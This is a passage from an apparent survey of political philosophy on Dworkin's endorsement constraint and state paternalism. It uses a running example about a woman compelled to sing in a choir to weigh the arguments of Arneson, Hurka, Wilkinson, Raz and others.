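The comparison is less decisive than Arneson suggests, because people who prefer the life with the poem may be thinking of what Samantha gave the world. But the example still counts against the constitutive view, which implies that Samantha's opinion can cancel the value of her achievement however badly she arrived at it. If she gave up her silly theory tomorrow, she would think she had been wrong about the value of writing the poem. She would hardly think that writing it had been worthless until then.

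Arneson also tests a weaker constraint, which requires only some positive attitude, such as a desire. This time Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her in return, but she has adopted a Stoic philosophy that treats such attachments as bad for her. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She is cheerful enough, thanks to everyday pleasures unrelated to her love or her poetry. Even the weaker constraint implies that the love has no value for her, which Arneson finds very hard to believe. This case is more strained than the first, because it is hard to imagine loving somebody deeply while in no sense wanting the relationship. Readers who can't imagine it will learn little from the case.

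Arneson thinks the constraint attracts so many people because they confuse a fact about psychology with a claim about value. People seldom get much out of things they consider worthless. Nora would probably skip practice, mumble the alto line and leave as soon as she could. That is a good practical reason not to conscript her, but it allows for exceptions, which the constitutive view does not.

Samantha's poem refutes the constraint as a claim about every good. It does not show that compulsory singing would benefit Nora, because nobody forced Samantha to write the poem, and she presumably tried to write it well.

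### What the person has to believe

A different objection concerns the content of the endorsement. If singing is good only when Nora believes that it is good, what must she believe? Hurka (2019), in *A Surprisingly Common Dilemma*, considers two answers. The first is that singing is good in itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. On the constitutive view this is false, so nobody could benefit from singing without being mistaken about it. The second is that singing is good only if she believes that it is good. But then the same question arises about the content of that inner belief, and so on without end. Hurka takes the argument from W. D. Ross, who used it in 1930 against the view that people do their duty only when they act from a sense of duty.

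Hurka argues that people who accept the constitutive view can't simply believe that singing is good and have no opinion about what else its goodness depends on. Suppose Nora accepts the view and knows that singing has every other merit it needs. She then knows that singing will be good if and only if she believes it is. Normally, whether a belief is true depends on facts that hold independently of it, but here she has no such fact to check.

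Liberals can avoid this problem by distinguishing what is good from what is good for someone. They can say that singing is good whatever Nora thinks, and that it becomes good *for her* when she recognises this. Her belief is then true, and there is no regress. Hurka accepts that this works but thinks it doesn't help defenders of neutrality, because the state could still promote activities that are good whatever anyone thinks of them.

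He is right about neutrality. But a paternalist wants to make Nora sing for her own good, and on the revised view she gains nothing until she sees the point of singing. The dilemma therefore narrows the constraint, which still counts against compelling people for their own good but not against compelling them for the sake of excellence.

### Banning only the worst activity

Suppose that someone could rank ten activities from best to worst. A law that banned only the tenth would leave people free to choose among the other nine. Hurka describes forbidding "a single worst activity" as a milder form of coercion. The endorsement constraint seems not to apply to such a law, because the law does not push anyone into an activity that they reject. Dworkin could still object that officials had narrowed the challenge in advance, but this objection depends on his challenge model, which Arneson attacked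 in 2003 and again in "Cracked Foundations of Liberal Equality" (2004).

Hurka then supposes that the banned activity is bad in itself, not merely less good than the others. A hypothetical man called Martin spends his evenings alone, gloating over the misfortunes of people he dislikes. He harms nobody, and he sincerely thinks this is an excellent way to live. Suppose each evening is worth −5. If the state could somehow stop him, and he took up something worth 0, he would gain 5 whether or not he endorsed the new activity, because it has no value that could depend on his endorsement.

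Even forcing Martin to sing would help him. On the constitutive view, singing that he does not endorse is worth 0, which is better than −5. The argument that compulsion defeats itself fails when the person would otherwise be doing something bad.

Liberals might try to avoid this result by applying the constitutive view to bad things as well. They could do this in more than one way, and each implies a different conclusion about Martin's evening.

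| When a bad activity makes a life worse | Martin endorses gloating | Martin is ashamed of gloating |
|---|---|---|
| Always | −5 | −5 |
| Only if he endorses it | −5 | 0 |
| Only if he thinks it bad | 0 | −5 |

Only the rule in the bottom row protects Martin from the paternalist, because it gives his contented gloating a value of 0 and leaves nothing to gain. But the rule also implies that his life gets worse when he sees what he has been doing, so a friend who cared about him would have a reason to keep him from seeing it. Hurka (2019) suggests the opposite in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*. Shame is the fitting response to one's own malice, and he argues that a malicious desire together with shame at it may contain some good that the desire alone lacks, even if the malice outweighs that good.

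Liberals do better to accept the top row and say that good things benefit a person only with her endorsement, while bad things harm her regardless. This position is coherent and fits Dworkin's claim, which was about what can make a life better, but it concedes Hurka's point.

How much they concede depends on how many harmless but bad activities there are. Hurka thinks that Kymlicka overlooks them because he has a "sunnier picture of human options", in which some are worthless but none is evil. Sládeček replies that a person can't legitimately endorse evil options, and that nobody gains a claim to cause suffering by endorsing it. This reply covers cruelty to others, which a liberal state forbids anyway, but it doesn't cover Martin's case.

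Hurka's own example is homosexuality. People who want to ban it, he points out, think it evil, not merely less valuable than heterosexual relationships, so they expect a ban to improve the lives of the people it restricts, whether or not those people agree. Sládeček objects that this is the opinion of particular groups, often religious ones, and no basis for law. Hurka's argument does not require him to share the opinion, but the example shows how easily others, including the majorities Mill worried about, could misuse the argument by calling what they dislike evil.

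It also reveals a gap in Dworkin's strategy. He wanted a reply to supporters of sodomy laws that would hold even if they were right that homosexual lives were worse. His reply holds if they think such lives are worth 1 instead of 6, but if they think them worth −5, he has to dispute their view of homosexuality after all.

Hurka extends the argument to activities worth exactly 0. Endorsement cannot add value to something that has none, so banning it cannot make anybody's life worse. Sládeček answers that people would lose a pleasure and resent losing it. This is a fair reply, but if pleasure is a good, a pleasant pastime was already worth more than 0. Nora enjoys the machines, so a ban would leave her worse off unless she found a better way to spend her evenings.

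### Whether other goods resemble worship

Nearly everyone who finds the endorsement constraint compelling starts with the example of prayer. Wall argued in 1998 that its defenders overgeneralise from this kind of example, and he repeats the charge in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The history of the idea makes the charge plausible. According to Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), supporters of state neutrality regard neutrality as "the appropriate generalization of the ideal of religious tolerance", a generalisation Locke had declined to make.

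Worship is unusual because so much of it consists in an attitude. Without the belief that prayer is worthwhile, little remains except kneeling and reciting. Friendship requires a different attitude, because a friend has to care about the other person but needn't have any view about whether friendship improves her own life. Knowledge requires even less, since a pupil who learns geometry under protest still knows it by the end of the year. Choral singing probably falls somewhere in between. Nora could learn to read music while thinking it pointless, but she could hardly sing with feeling.

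A liberal might reply that geometry benefits the reluctant pupil only because it is useful to her later, and that Dworkin never applied his claim to useful things. Anyone who thinks that understanding the world is itself part of a good life will reject this reply. Wall's charge doesn't refute the constraint, but it means that liberals have to argue for it one good at a time. Their case is strong when the good is religion, which states have often forced on people.

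### People who value what they do not do

It can also be unclear whether a person endorses something. Sládeček gives the example of the many adults who think that Shakespeare's plays are important and that schools should teach them, but who have no wish to read or watch them. These people judge the plays valuable but have not made them part of their own lives.

In 2003 Arneson used this kind of attitude, which he calls weak endorsement, against Dworkin. Someone weakly endorses an activity if he considers it valuable but does not regard it as an aim worth pursuing himself. For example, a man who spends his weekends on the couch with a beer might readily agree that achieving something difficult is worth more. A law that pushed him into that kind of activity would not violate the constraint, because he already endorses what it makes him do. The constraint therefore permits strong paternalism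 towards him, and probably towards a great many other people.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) distinguishes people whose judgements are mistaken by a standard within their own outlook from people whose judgements are mistaken only by someone else's standard. The man on the couch may be wrong by his own standard. Nora is wrong by hers only if she privately admits that singing is a better way to spend an evening, and Arneson's argument applies to her only in that case.

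Sládeček replies that a man can value achievement above leisure without approving of a law that forces him to give up his leisure. He adds that people may value an easy-going life at one time and a more focused one at another, and need not think the easy-going years worthless. Both points are true, but neither restores the constraint as an objection to the law, because the constraint requires only that the man endorse the activity, not that he endorse being forced into it. An objection to the force itself needs a different argument, such as an appeal to sovereignty. Weak endorsement therefore leaves the constraint intact but shows that it forbids little.

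### Wilkinson's dilemma

Liberals could answer Arneson by demanding a stronger kind of endorsement, but they would then face more cases like Samantha's. Wilkinson (2003) develops this sort of difficulty into a dilemma in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*. He argues that when people make certain serious mistakes about their lives, the constraint either implies conclusions nobody could believe or covers too few cases to block all the paternalism Dworkin opposes.

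Suppose instead that Nora refuses to join the choir because she mistakenly believes that choirs sing only hymns. If her actual opinion decides whether singing can benefit her, this mistake makes singing worthless to her, which is very hard to believe. If only a well-informed opinion counts, her refusal no longer shows that singing can't benefit her, and officials can say that she would endorse it if she knew more about it. Liberals can make the constraint more believable by correcting more of her mistakes before they consult her opinion, but it then excludes less.

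The philosopher James Griffin tried to combine the two standards. On his view, something benefits a person if she would want it when fully informed, but only once she actually wants it. A fully informed Nora might want to study quantum physics, yet studying it does her no good while she has no interest in it. This view faces the first half of the dilemma again, because Nora's lack of interest may rest on a silly mistake, so Arneson gives Griffin the same answer he gives Dworkin.

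*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* offers a compromise that replaces endorsement with a weaker requirement, that the person would not reject the good after sincere reflection, free from false information and distorted thinking. Samantha's poem meets this requirement, since she dismissed it because of a theory she had never examined. Indifference does not count as rejection. What matters is how someone reached her judgement, not whether it is correct. The paper's main example is a state that disadvantages people for not living in nuclear families. If someone knows that way of life well and still finds on reflection that it has no meaning for her, the fact that intimate relationships are good is not enough to make it benefit her.

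This negative constraint avoids the incredible verdicts but excludes much less paternalism than Dworkin hoped. Nora has heard the case for singing and is not interested, which sounds more like indifference than considered rejection, so on the revised view the choir might well do her good. Even if she insisted that she rejected it, officials could point out that she has never sung in a choir and so does not know what she is rejecting. The constraint protects people who have thoughtful objections to a good they know well, but most people have no such objections to most of the goods they neglect.

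Wilkinson also attacks the argument from integrity, which he regards as Dworkin's main support for the constraint. People ordinarily lose their integrity through what they do themselves, and other people cannot directly take it from them. If the law sends Nora to rehearsals against her will, she has not betrayed her convictions. Dworkin's own example of a Jehovah's Witness points the same way. The man asks for a blood transfusion that his religious convictions forbid, and Dworkin holds that his right to choose entitles him to it. But the man is choosing against his own critical interests, so a concern for his integrity would seem to favour refusing him. This criticism removes a reason for believing the constraint, though someone could still believe it on other grounds. (Wilkinson's remaining objection is that the constraint gives no sensible verdict on people who change their minds about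 their lives.)

### Arneson's own limits on paternalism

Arneson still sees reasons to limit what the state does to improve people's lives. A law meant for people who choose badly will also restrict people who choose well, and singling out the bad choosers would humiliate them. He also counts autonomy among the things that make a life go well, so a person's loss of autonomy from an intervention may outweigh its other benefits to her.

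According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, this last point brings back the endorsement requirement that Arneson had rejected. He defines autonomy as pursuing goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny, which seems to require endorsing them. But Arneson can reply that this makes endorsement necessary for only one good among several, not for all of them. Suppose that forcing Nora to sing lowers her well-being by 4 because she loses autonomy. If the singing itself adds 3, she is worse off overall, but if it adds 6, she is better off. On the constitutive view, singing that she doesn't endorse would add nothing to offset the loss.

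### Spouses and states

In "Indirect Perfectionism", Hurka imagines a philosopher who believes that reading philosophy is the best thing he could be doing but cannot resist the television. His wife forces or tricks him into reading. Hurka thinks this can benefit the man, because he already values what she is making him do. He also thinks pressure can give people good motives they lack, since by doing something regularly they may come to do it for the right reasons. He concludes that a state may sometimes use mild coercion to the same end.

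Sládeček accepts that the husband might not mind his wife switching off the television, but doubts that he would feel the same if the police came round to do it, or if a censor scrambled all the trivial programmes. Sládeček's explanation is that people give those close to them a licence that they do not give the state. This licence does not depend on the wife's knowing her husband better, since the state may know that he ought to have a vaccination while she has read on some obscure internet forum that vaccines are dangerous. Sládeček also holds that a state forfeits its legitimacy if it deceives its citizens or works through a hidden agenda.

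This is a good reason not to infer what a government may do from what a spouse may do. But it does not undermine Hurka's claim about benefit. If an evening of philosophy does the man good when his wife insists on it, it would presumably do him some good if a policeman insisted, even if he resented it more. Sládeček has changed the question from what helps a person to who may interfere with him. The idea of a licence also needs more explanation, since the man never formally authorised his wife to hide the remote control, and elected governments claim that voters have authorised them.

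Weinstock (1999), in *Neutralizing Perfection*, likewise defends neutrality against Hurka without making it depend on the constraint. He thinks critics are wrong to treat neutrality as a principle of "unrestricted scope and force". He also holds that reason is relevant to beliefs about the good life but does not settle them, so people can think carefully and still disagree. If he is right, a state that enforces one of these beliefs cannot tell everyone who dissents that they have reasoned badly.

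Weinstock assumes for this argument that the beliefs in question meet some minimum standard of rationality, so the argument doesn't protect beliefs that fall below it. Liberals who rely on the argument could accept Hurka's ban where nobody has a reasonable defence of the worst activity, and reject it where the claim that the activity is bad is itself in dispute, as with homosexuality. Nora's well-informed preference for the machines would probably meet the standard, so these liberals would leave her alone without having to deny that the choir could do her good.

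## Coercion now and endorsement later, 1989 to 2012

Someone could accept the constitutive view and still want the state to conscript Nora, hoping that she will come to endorse singing, much as Proast hoped that penalties would lead dissenters to change their minds. This is awkward for Dworkin and Kymlicka, because such a paternalist can accept everything they say about the value of endorsement.

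### How small a chance would be enough

Suppose the invented values used earlier for one evening now apply to a year of evenings, so a year of endorsed gambling is worth 1, a year of forced singing 0 and a year of endorsed singing 6. If the state leaves Nora alone to gamble for twenty-three years, her evenings are worth 23 in all. If it instead makes her sing for three years, and she then loves the choir and stays for another twenty, her evenings are worth 120, all from the endorsed years.

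The attempt may fail. Nora may count the days until the order expires and go straight back to the machines, in which case her evenings are worth 20. She has then lost 3 compared with being left alone, whereas success would have gained her 97. If *p* is the probability that she comes to endorse singing, compulsion has the higher expected value when

120*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 23,

which is true whenever *p* is greater than 0.03. A government that cared only about the expected value of Nora's evenings would conscript her if it thought the chance of converting her was better than 3 in 100.

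More generally, if compulsion lasts *c* years and leaves *n* years afterwards, and a year of endorsed gambling is worth *g* and a year of endorsed singing *s*, the chance of success has to exceed *cg*/[*n*(*s* − *g*)]. If singing is worth 2 instead of 6, this threshold rises to 15 per cent. With singing still worth 6, it is 20 per cent if Nora has only three years left to sing when the order expires, or about 19 per cent if a failed attempt also spoils the machines for her, so that her remaining evenings are worth nothing. The calculation leaves out her resentment and the burden on everyone else, and it compares compulsion only with doing nothing.

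These are good reasons for caution, and how often people really come to endorse what they were forced to do is a question of fact. But Dworkin and Kymlicka wanted to show that compulsion could not improve Nora's life, and the constitutive view alone does not show this. To deny that the twenty good years count as an improvement, they have to find something wrong with her endorsement.

### Dworkin's conditions

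Dworkin replies that later endorsement counts only if it is genuine. As Robert Young explains in *John Stuart Mill, Ronald Dworkin, and Paternalism* (2008), Dworkin excludes endorsement produced by chemical or electrical brainwashing, by fear, or by any other method that weakens a person's ability to think critically about whether the change is good.

The challenge model explains why he would say this, since a judgement that somebody else has put in Nora's head is not her achievement. On Clayton's stricter account of Dworkin, a change of outlook is genuine only if it comes about through the person's own reflection on the comparative merits of different ways of living, so people also need an education that equips them to compare.

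The two formulations can give different answers. Suppose that Nora grows fond of singing through habit alone, and that her judgement remains as good as ever. She passes the first test because nothing has weakened her judgement, but she fails the second because reflection did not cause the change. Many ordinary attachments, such as fondness for a street one walks down every day, would also fail the second test.

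Dworkin thinks the criminal law fails even the milder test. In "Liberal Community" he argues that threats of punishment corrupt critical judgement, so any endorsement they produce does not count, even when it is sincere. If he is right, the state can never reach the 120.

Dworkin's claim is doubtful as a generalisation about psychology. A prisoner whose interrogator will release him once he recants is in no state to weigh doctrines. Nora's position is different because the law punishes her only for staying away, not for telling everyone at rehearsal that the music is dreadful. By the third year she may think about the penalty as rarely as a commuter with a ticket thinks about the fine for travelling without one. She first went out of fear, but fear need not explain why she now likes being there. Dworkin's argument is much stronger against a law that releases people early if they profess to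 have changed their minds, because their freedom then depends on the opinion itself.

### The piano lessons

Ronald Dworkin himself allows one kind of compulsion that depends on later approval, as when parents force a child to take piano lessons and the child is eventually glad of them. If the child never becomes glad of them, he has lost little, since he can live without the piano. Gerald Dworkin had similarly described parental paternalism in 1972 as a wager that the child will one day see its wisdom.

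The case is compatible with the constitutive view. The lessons gave the boy a skill that he now uses for something he endorses, so he can have benefited from them as a means even if he hated every one. Likewise, in the calculation, Nora's three forced years have no value in themselves and matter only because of what follows.

Dworkin limits the concession by considering what happens if the approval never comes. The compulsion must be "sufficiently short-term and limited", in the words that Young quotes, that it would not then significantly restrict the person's choices. (A misprint in *Sovereign Virtue* obscured the condition. Wilkinson had to insert a missing "not" to make sense of the passage, and Dworkin later published a corrected version.)

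He doesn't say exactly how short is short enough. Piano lessons may go on for years, but they take up only an hour or two a week and don't interfere with the rest of the child's life. An order that took all of Nora's evenings for three years would surely break the rule, but an order to attend on Tuesdays for one term is much closer to the lessons. If it failed, she would have lost about a dozen evenings.

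Dworkin could object that Nora is an adult. Somebody has to decide how a child spends his time, and a child has few settled convictions to override. These are good reasons to let parents decide for children what officials may not decide for adults, but they don't explain why later approval should make a boy's forced lessons worthwhile and not a woman's forced rehearsals. If the only objection to making Nora rehearse is that she is entitled to refuse, the argument has returned to Feinberg's personal sovereignty.

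### Wolfe's charge of arbitrariness

Christopher Wolfe argues in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Dworkin first concedes that later endorsement can vindicate paternalism and then tries to impose "arbitrary limits" on it. The objection is serious, because if later approval gives the activity its value, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the compulsion was brief. Brevity may even be a disadvantage. A child forced to practise the piano for three months may learn only to hate scales, but if he is kept at it for three years he may be able to play something he likes. Longer compulsion is a greater burden in the calculation, but it may also raise *p*.

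Dworkin's limit on duration also fits badly with Wolfe's point that the law inevitably shapes people's convictions. Wolfe suggests that suppressing racist expression might in principle be good for racists themselves, though he leaves open whether a government would be wise to try. A man who grew up under such a law might be glad not to share his grandfather's opinions. The law would have influenced him slowly and diffusely, rather than forcing him into something for a fixed term and then releasing him to think it over, so Dworkin's limit hardly applies to it.

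The most natural defence of the limit treats it as a precaution. Nobody can tell in advance who will later endorse being coerced, so a cautious liberal lets parents and teachers risk a little of other people's time but not a lot. This is sensible, but it turns the limit into a rule about acceptable risk, and a paternalist who thinks the benefit is large enough will want to risk more. An appeal to ethical integrity would protect Nora from being forced into a convent, but probably not from the Tuesdays.

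Young has a different reason for tolerating small restrictions. He would sometimes let the state override a person's choices of incidental importance to protect their ability to make choices that shape their life as a whole. The state would have to show that the restriction was necessary, and consider how serious the harm was, how far the intervention went and whether it would make people dependent.

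His examples suggest that duration is a poor measure of how deeply compulsion affects someone. Many countries make employees pay into a pension throughout their working lives, and most employees barely notice. A commander who orders a firefighter to stay out of a burning building restrains him for a few minutes, but may stop him from acting on what he most admires in himself. Young's account therefore replaces Dworkin's limit with a better one, but it does not support conscripting Nora. She could stop gambling whenever she chose, so the machines do not threaten her ability to run her life.

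### Whether Nora's conversion is genuine

Suppose the order has expired. The arcade is still open, but Nora sings four nights a week and sincerely says she has never had better evenings. To decide whether her endorsement counts, some philosophers ask how it arose, some ask whether she would accept how it arose, and some ask only whether it now responds to reasons.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting, without noticing, to what they can get, and he thinks such preferences are not autonomous. Nora's love of singing may be adaptive in this sense. She could not leave the choir for three years, so it was convenient to decide that singing was delightful and that the machines had been dull all along.

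Elster distinguishes this from learning. Someone who has tried two ways of living and found one better will usually go on preferring it when her options change again, whereas the fox will want the grapes as soon as somebody lowers the branch. Elster also argues that if a person knows she is free not to do something, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. Nora passes both tests, because she has known for some time that she could go back to the arcade and hasn't gone. She could not have passed if the order had no end, or if officials had closed the arcade while she was away. In either case, even Nora might be unable to tell whether she loved singing or had merely adapted to losing the arcade.

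David Enoch later suggested that adaptive preferences may be preferences that people form for the wrong kind of reason. The fox has a reason to stop wanting the grapes, because wanting them makes him miserable, but his misery is no evidence about how they taste. In her second year Nora likewise had a strong reason to wish that she liked singing. If that wish explains her enthusiasm now, she is enthusiastic for the wrong kind of reason. If she is enthusiastic because she has learned to hear the alto line against the others, her reason is a good one, even though she would never have learned to hear it that way without the order.

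A much stricter test of origins, one that disqualified any attitude that outside pressure helped to produce, would disqualify too much, because parents, schools and advertisers have shaped most of what anyone values. Nora's original fondness for the machines might fail as well, since the arcade's owner chose the lights and noises to make people want to play. Her gambling would then have been worth 0 all along, and the paternalist would have nothing to lose by forcing her to stop. Liberals therefore need a test that excludes coerced attitudes without excluding the attitudes they want to protect.

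The American philosopher John Christman makes the person's own view of the history central. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) he holds that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and she must not be deceiving herself. Nora certainly resisted the rehearsals. It is harder to say whether she resisted *liking* them. She may have come to like them without noticing, and once she noticed, she may have been pleased or have fought the feeling for a month out of pride. It seems odd that the value of the next twenty years should depend on which of these happened.

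Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), avoids the oddity. The test is now whether Nora would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. She could feel no such alienation and still be furious with the government, just as a man who learned to read in prison may think his sentence unjust without wanting to give up reading.

A treatment powerful enough to make Nora love the choir might also make her approve of the treatment. Christman's requirement that her reflection be undistorted is supposed to exclude such cases. But once that requirement is met, it is unclear how much is added by her accepting how she came to love the choir. Her acceptance is only as reliable as her judgement, and if her judgement is sound, she can assess the singing directly.

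Others look mainly at the person's current attitude. George Sher, whose *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) defends perfectionism, makes later endorsement part of his answer to critics who say that perfectionist policies violate autonomy. Wilkinson notes that Sher's condition is that the person responds to reasons. People may take up an activity under pressure and continue because they have come to see what is good about it. Sher thinks the pressure then no longer explains their conduct in a way that threatens their autonomy. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), likewise thinks that indoctrination or another tainted origin need not make a person's endorsement of her life inauthentic.

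Nora passes the test if she can say what she finds in singing, would leave if the choir became bad, and could still take seriously an argument that she was wasting her time. This test matches how people treat most of their attitudes. Many adults owe their love of books to a school they had to attend, and few of them think they should value books less because of it. Dworkin would also have trouble rejecting the test, since his own condition was that a person should keep the ability to consider the merits of the change.

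This test worries people because it largely ignores the methods used to change someone's attitudes. If somebody secretly drugged Nora into loving the choir but left her critical powers intact, she would pass once she had thought it over and found good reasons to stay. One response is that her endorsement is still defective, which again raises the question of which origins taint an attitude and why. Another is that her life has improved, but whoever drugged her still wronged her. The second response is simpler and leaves her with a good complaint. But a liberal who gives this response about the drug can hardly refuse to give it about the order to attend rehearsals, and he must then give up the claim that coercion cannot improve a life.

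### Which judgement counts when someone changes her mind

Nora once thought choirs were pointless, and now thinks the same of the machines. Wilkinson thinks the endorsement constraint cannot handle such changes of mind. Suppose she had already spent ten happy years at the machines when the order arrived. If the state had left her alone, her thirty-three years there would have been worth 33 in total. The value of the life she actually led depends on which of her judgements counts.

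| Judgement that counts | Ten years of gambling | Three forced years | Twenty years of willing singing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she held at the time | 10 | 0 | 120 | 130 |
| Her latest one | 0 | 18 | 120 | 138 |
| Any favourable one | 10 | 18 | 120 | 148 |
| Her original one | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first calculation used the rule in the top row. That rule prevents later insight from changing the value of earlier years, so Samantha could never redeem the time she spent on her poem, even by giving up her silly theory.

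Letting her latest judgement decide has worse consequences. If a nun lost her faith in her last week, her fifty years of devotion would count as worthless. Derek Parfit imagined poets who become worse judges of their own work as they age, and nobody would give their final opinions special authority. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin likewise puts the convictions people held before they developed dementia ahead of their later ones, because he thinks they can no longer form a view of their lives as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska replied in 1999 that some patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. The dispute continues in work such as Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), on whether people who decide for such patients should follow values the patients have lost.

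Counting any favourable judgement as endorsement is absurdly generous, because a moment's enthusiasm would then be enough to give value to a decade of someone's life. The constraint also has a problem with options that a person gives up. Young argues that Dworkin treats endorsement as all or nothing, so an option Nora drops for a better one seems to lose all its value for her. It is more plausible that she still sees some value in it, but less than in its replacement.

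Perhaps we should go by the judgement Nora made when she was best placed to judge. This rule explains why we discount the ageing poets, and it may be the most sensible one available. But it doesn't obviously help the liberal. After three years in the choir, Nora has tried both ways of spending an evening, not just one. Unless the compulsion damaged her judgement, she is better placed to judge now than she was before.

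The coerced conversion is a loss only under the rule in the bottom row. Under that rule, the value of singing depends on what Nora thought of it before she had ever tried it, so the total would be the same if a friend had talked her into joining. Kymlicka could not accept this, because he wants people to be free to revise their beliefs so that their lives can improve. Liberals therefore have to accept that a change of mind can make a life better, and they can exclude Nora's only by asking again whether it was genuine.

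### Clarke's cumulative case

Simon Clarke's *Foundations of Freedom* (2012) examines whether concern for people's welfare gives good reasons to leave them free. According to James Wakefield's review for the website E-IR, Clarke works through seven kinds of argument, including those from pleasure, self-development, autonomy and endorsement, and finds none decisive. Each gives freedom some support, however, and he thinks that any proposed restriction has to overcome them together, case by case. He concludes that a person's welfare usually requires her liberty, but that the state should impose a restriction if it would make her better off and nothing else counts against it.

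The endorsement chapter covers two versions of the constraint. The stronger version requires that a person actively endorse an end for it to be valuable, while the weaker requires only that she not be averse to it. Compulsion is easier to justify under the weaker version. If Nora stopped minding the rehearsals after two months, singing would begin to do her good then, long before she came to love it.

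In a less familiar argument, Clarke says that paternalism could be justified only if people had sound reasons to trust the authority practising it, yet being treated paternalistically is itself a reason to trust that authority less. This matters for the wager on Nora, because the calculation depended on officials releasing her after three years whatever she thought of the choir. Officials who expected her to thank them might decide that she needed a fourth year. Each extension would look reasonable on its own, because the years already spent cannot be recovered and a chance of success above 1 in 100 would be enough to justify one more.

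## Taxes, subsidies and the charge of manipulation, 1986 to the present

The state could also try to influence Nora's choices with a tax on the machines or a subsidy for the choir. Neither policy makes her do anything she considers worthless, so the endorsement constraint gives liberals little reason to object. Mill accepted a special tax on alcohol only because the treasury needed the money. Since 1986 some liberals have gone further and argued that the state may use taxes and subsidies to give people better lives. Critics call this manipulation or say it treats adults as unable to judge their own good.

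### Raz on autonomy and bad options

Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, made the most influential case for these milder methods in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thinks an autonomous person is part author of her own life, which requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence from other people's wills. Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can make only minor choices, such as when to eat and sleep. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that the man cannot lead his life on his own terms even if nobody pushed him in.

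Raz also thinks that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good" (quoted in Penner, *Taking Raz Seriously*). Someone who freely chooses a worthless life gains nothing from having chosen it freely. The state can therefore remove a bad option without taking valuable autonomy from anyone, as long as enough good ones remain. If gambling is worthless, this seems to allow a ban on Nora's machines.

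Raz resists such bans because prison deprives a person of good options as well as bad ones, and any coercion subjects one person's will to another's. He concludes that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm. His harm principle is looser than Mill's, since it covers harm to the person coerced. It also counts failing to provide other people with the options they need as harming them, so the state may tax citizens to pay for those options. *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), the chapter that sets this out, reconciles perfectionism with the harm principle by recommending a perfectionism that avoids coercion. The state should ensure that good options exist and let people choose among them.

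*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that both of Raz's claims about bad options are too strong. If Nora has wasted ten years, it seems to matter that she, and not someone else, wasted them. Wall thinks that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. But he also describes "enticing" options, which people tend to take up once they are available and which may lead them where they had not wanted to go. Adding such an option can make people less autonomous even though it gives them more to choose from. Gambling machines fit this description for many players, though not for Nora, who is doing what she intends to do.

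### Quong's dilemma for Raz

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that Raz cannot both oppose coercion and favour subsidies. *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) sets out Quong's argument. Raz's case against coercion has a normative premise, that we should not reduce people's ability to choose the good in order to stop them choosing badly. Its factual premise is that the state has no practical way to block bad options by force without blocking good ones too. Quong denies the factual premise. A small fine for using gambling machines would leave Nora free to sing, play chess or stay at home.

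Raz could answer that even a small fine subjects Nora's will to the state's. But Quong thinks a subsidy designed to change her behaviour does the same. If he is right, Raz must either give up subsidies or allow some coercion for people's own good, and a theory that allows such coercion is no longer liberal.

Colburn replies that successful coercion also damages autonomy because it always reduces a person's responsibility for what she does. To be the author of her life, she has to be responsible for how it goes. This suggests that threats reduce responsibility in a way that prices do not. We do not blame a cashier for handing over money at gunpoint, but we do hold people responsible for what they buy in a sale. If Nora joined the choir because it was cheap, she would still be responsible for joining.

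The argument works less well against bans than against compulsory singing. Suppose the state closed the arcade and Nora took up chess. She would deserve no credit for giving up gambling, but she would be as responsible for her chess as any other player. Kramer's *One Cheer for Autonomy-centered Perfectionism* also defends Raz against the charge of inconsistency, although Kramer favours a different kind of perfectionism.

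### Whether a price can coerce

All this assumes that subsidies are not coercive, which Jeremy Waldron disputed in a 1989 article on Raz. He wrote that the state might not show its guns when it funds a museum, but "ultimately it is what it is on account of its guns".

Oran Moked answered this in 2009. He points out that a government coerces nobody when it gives a poet a medal, and that people are free not to visit a museum, even if taxes paid for the building. He allows that a request can work as a threat. An employee may fear what will happen if she turns down her manager's invitation, however polite, and citizens may have similar fears about a government that punishes people without warning. But if a government keeps to its published rules, people can safely ignore its recommendations.

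A choir subsidy combines a threat with an offer. The state threatens to penalize Nora if she doesn't pay her taxes, whether or not she joins the choir. It also offers her cheap membership, which she can decline. So the state coerces her into helping to pay for the choir, but not into singing in it.

A tax on gambling is different because the compulsory payment falls on the activity the state wants to discourage. Waldron compares such a tax to a robber's threat, which attaches death to the option of keeping one's money. Moked replies that an added burden coerces only if it is large enough to remove the option. A $1 tax on a $10 activity does not do that, but a $1,000 tax would for most people. This test also avoids the need to decide the normal price of gambling.

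Moked concludes that objections to coercion cannot support a complete ban on perfectionism, because many perfectionist policies do not coerce anyone into or out of a way of life. At most, these objections support a ban on the policies that do. But people are still forced to pay the taxes that fund subsidies. Moked notes that a government could use the proceeds of a lottery instead, so that the money came from willing gamblers, but he considers this answer too easy. Most real subsidies are funded by taxes, and anyone who defends them has to justify making people pay.

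Mang argues that taxing people who get nothing from art to pay for museums does not threaten their pursuit of their own way of life. He thinks such indirect coercion is justified if the state uses the money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way, and if each type of policy is of considerable and undeniable importance to public welfare.

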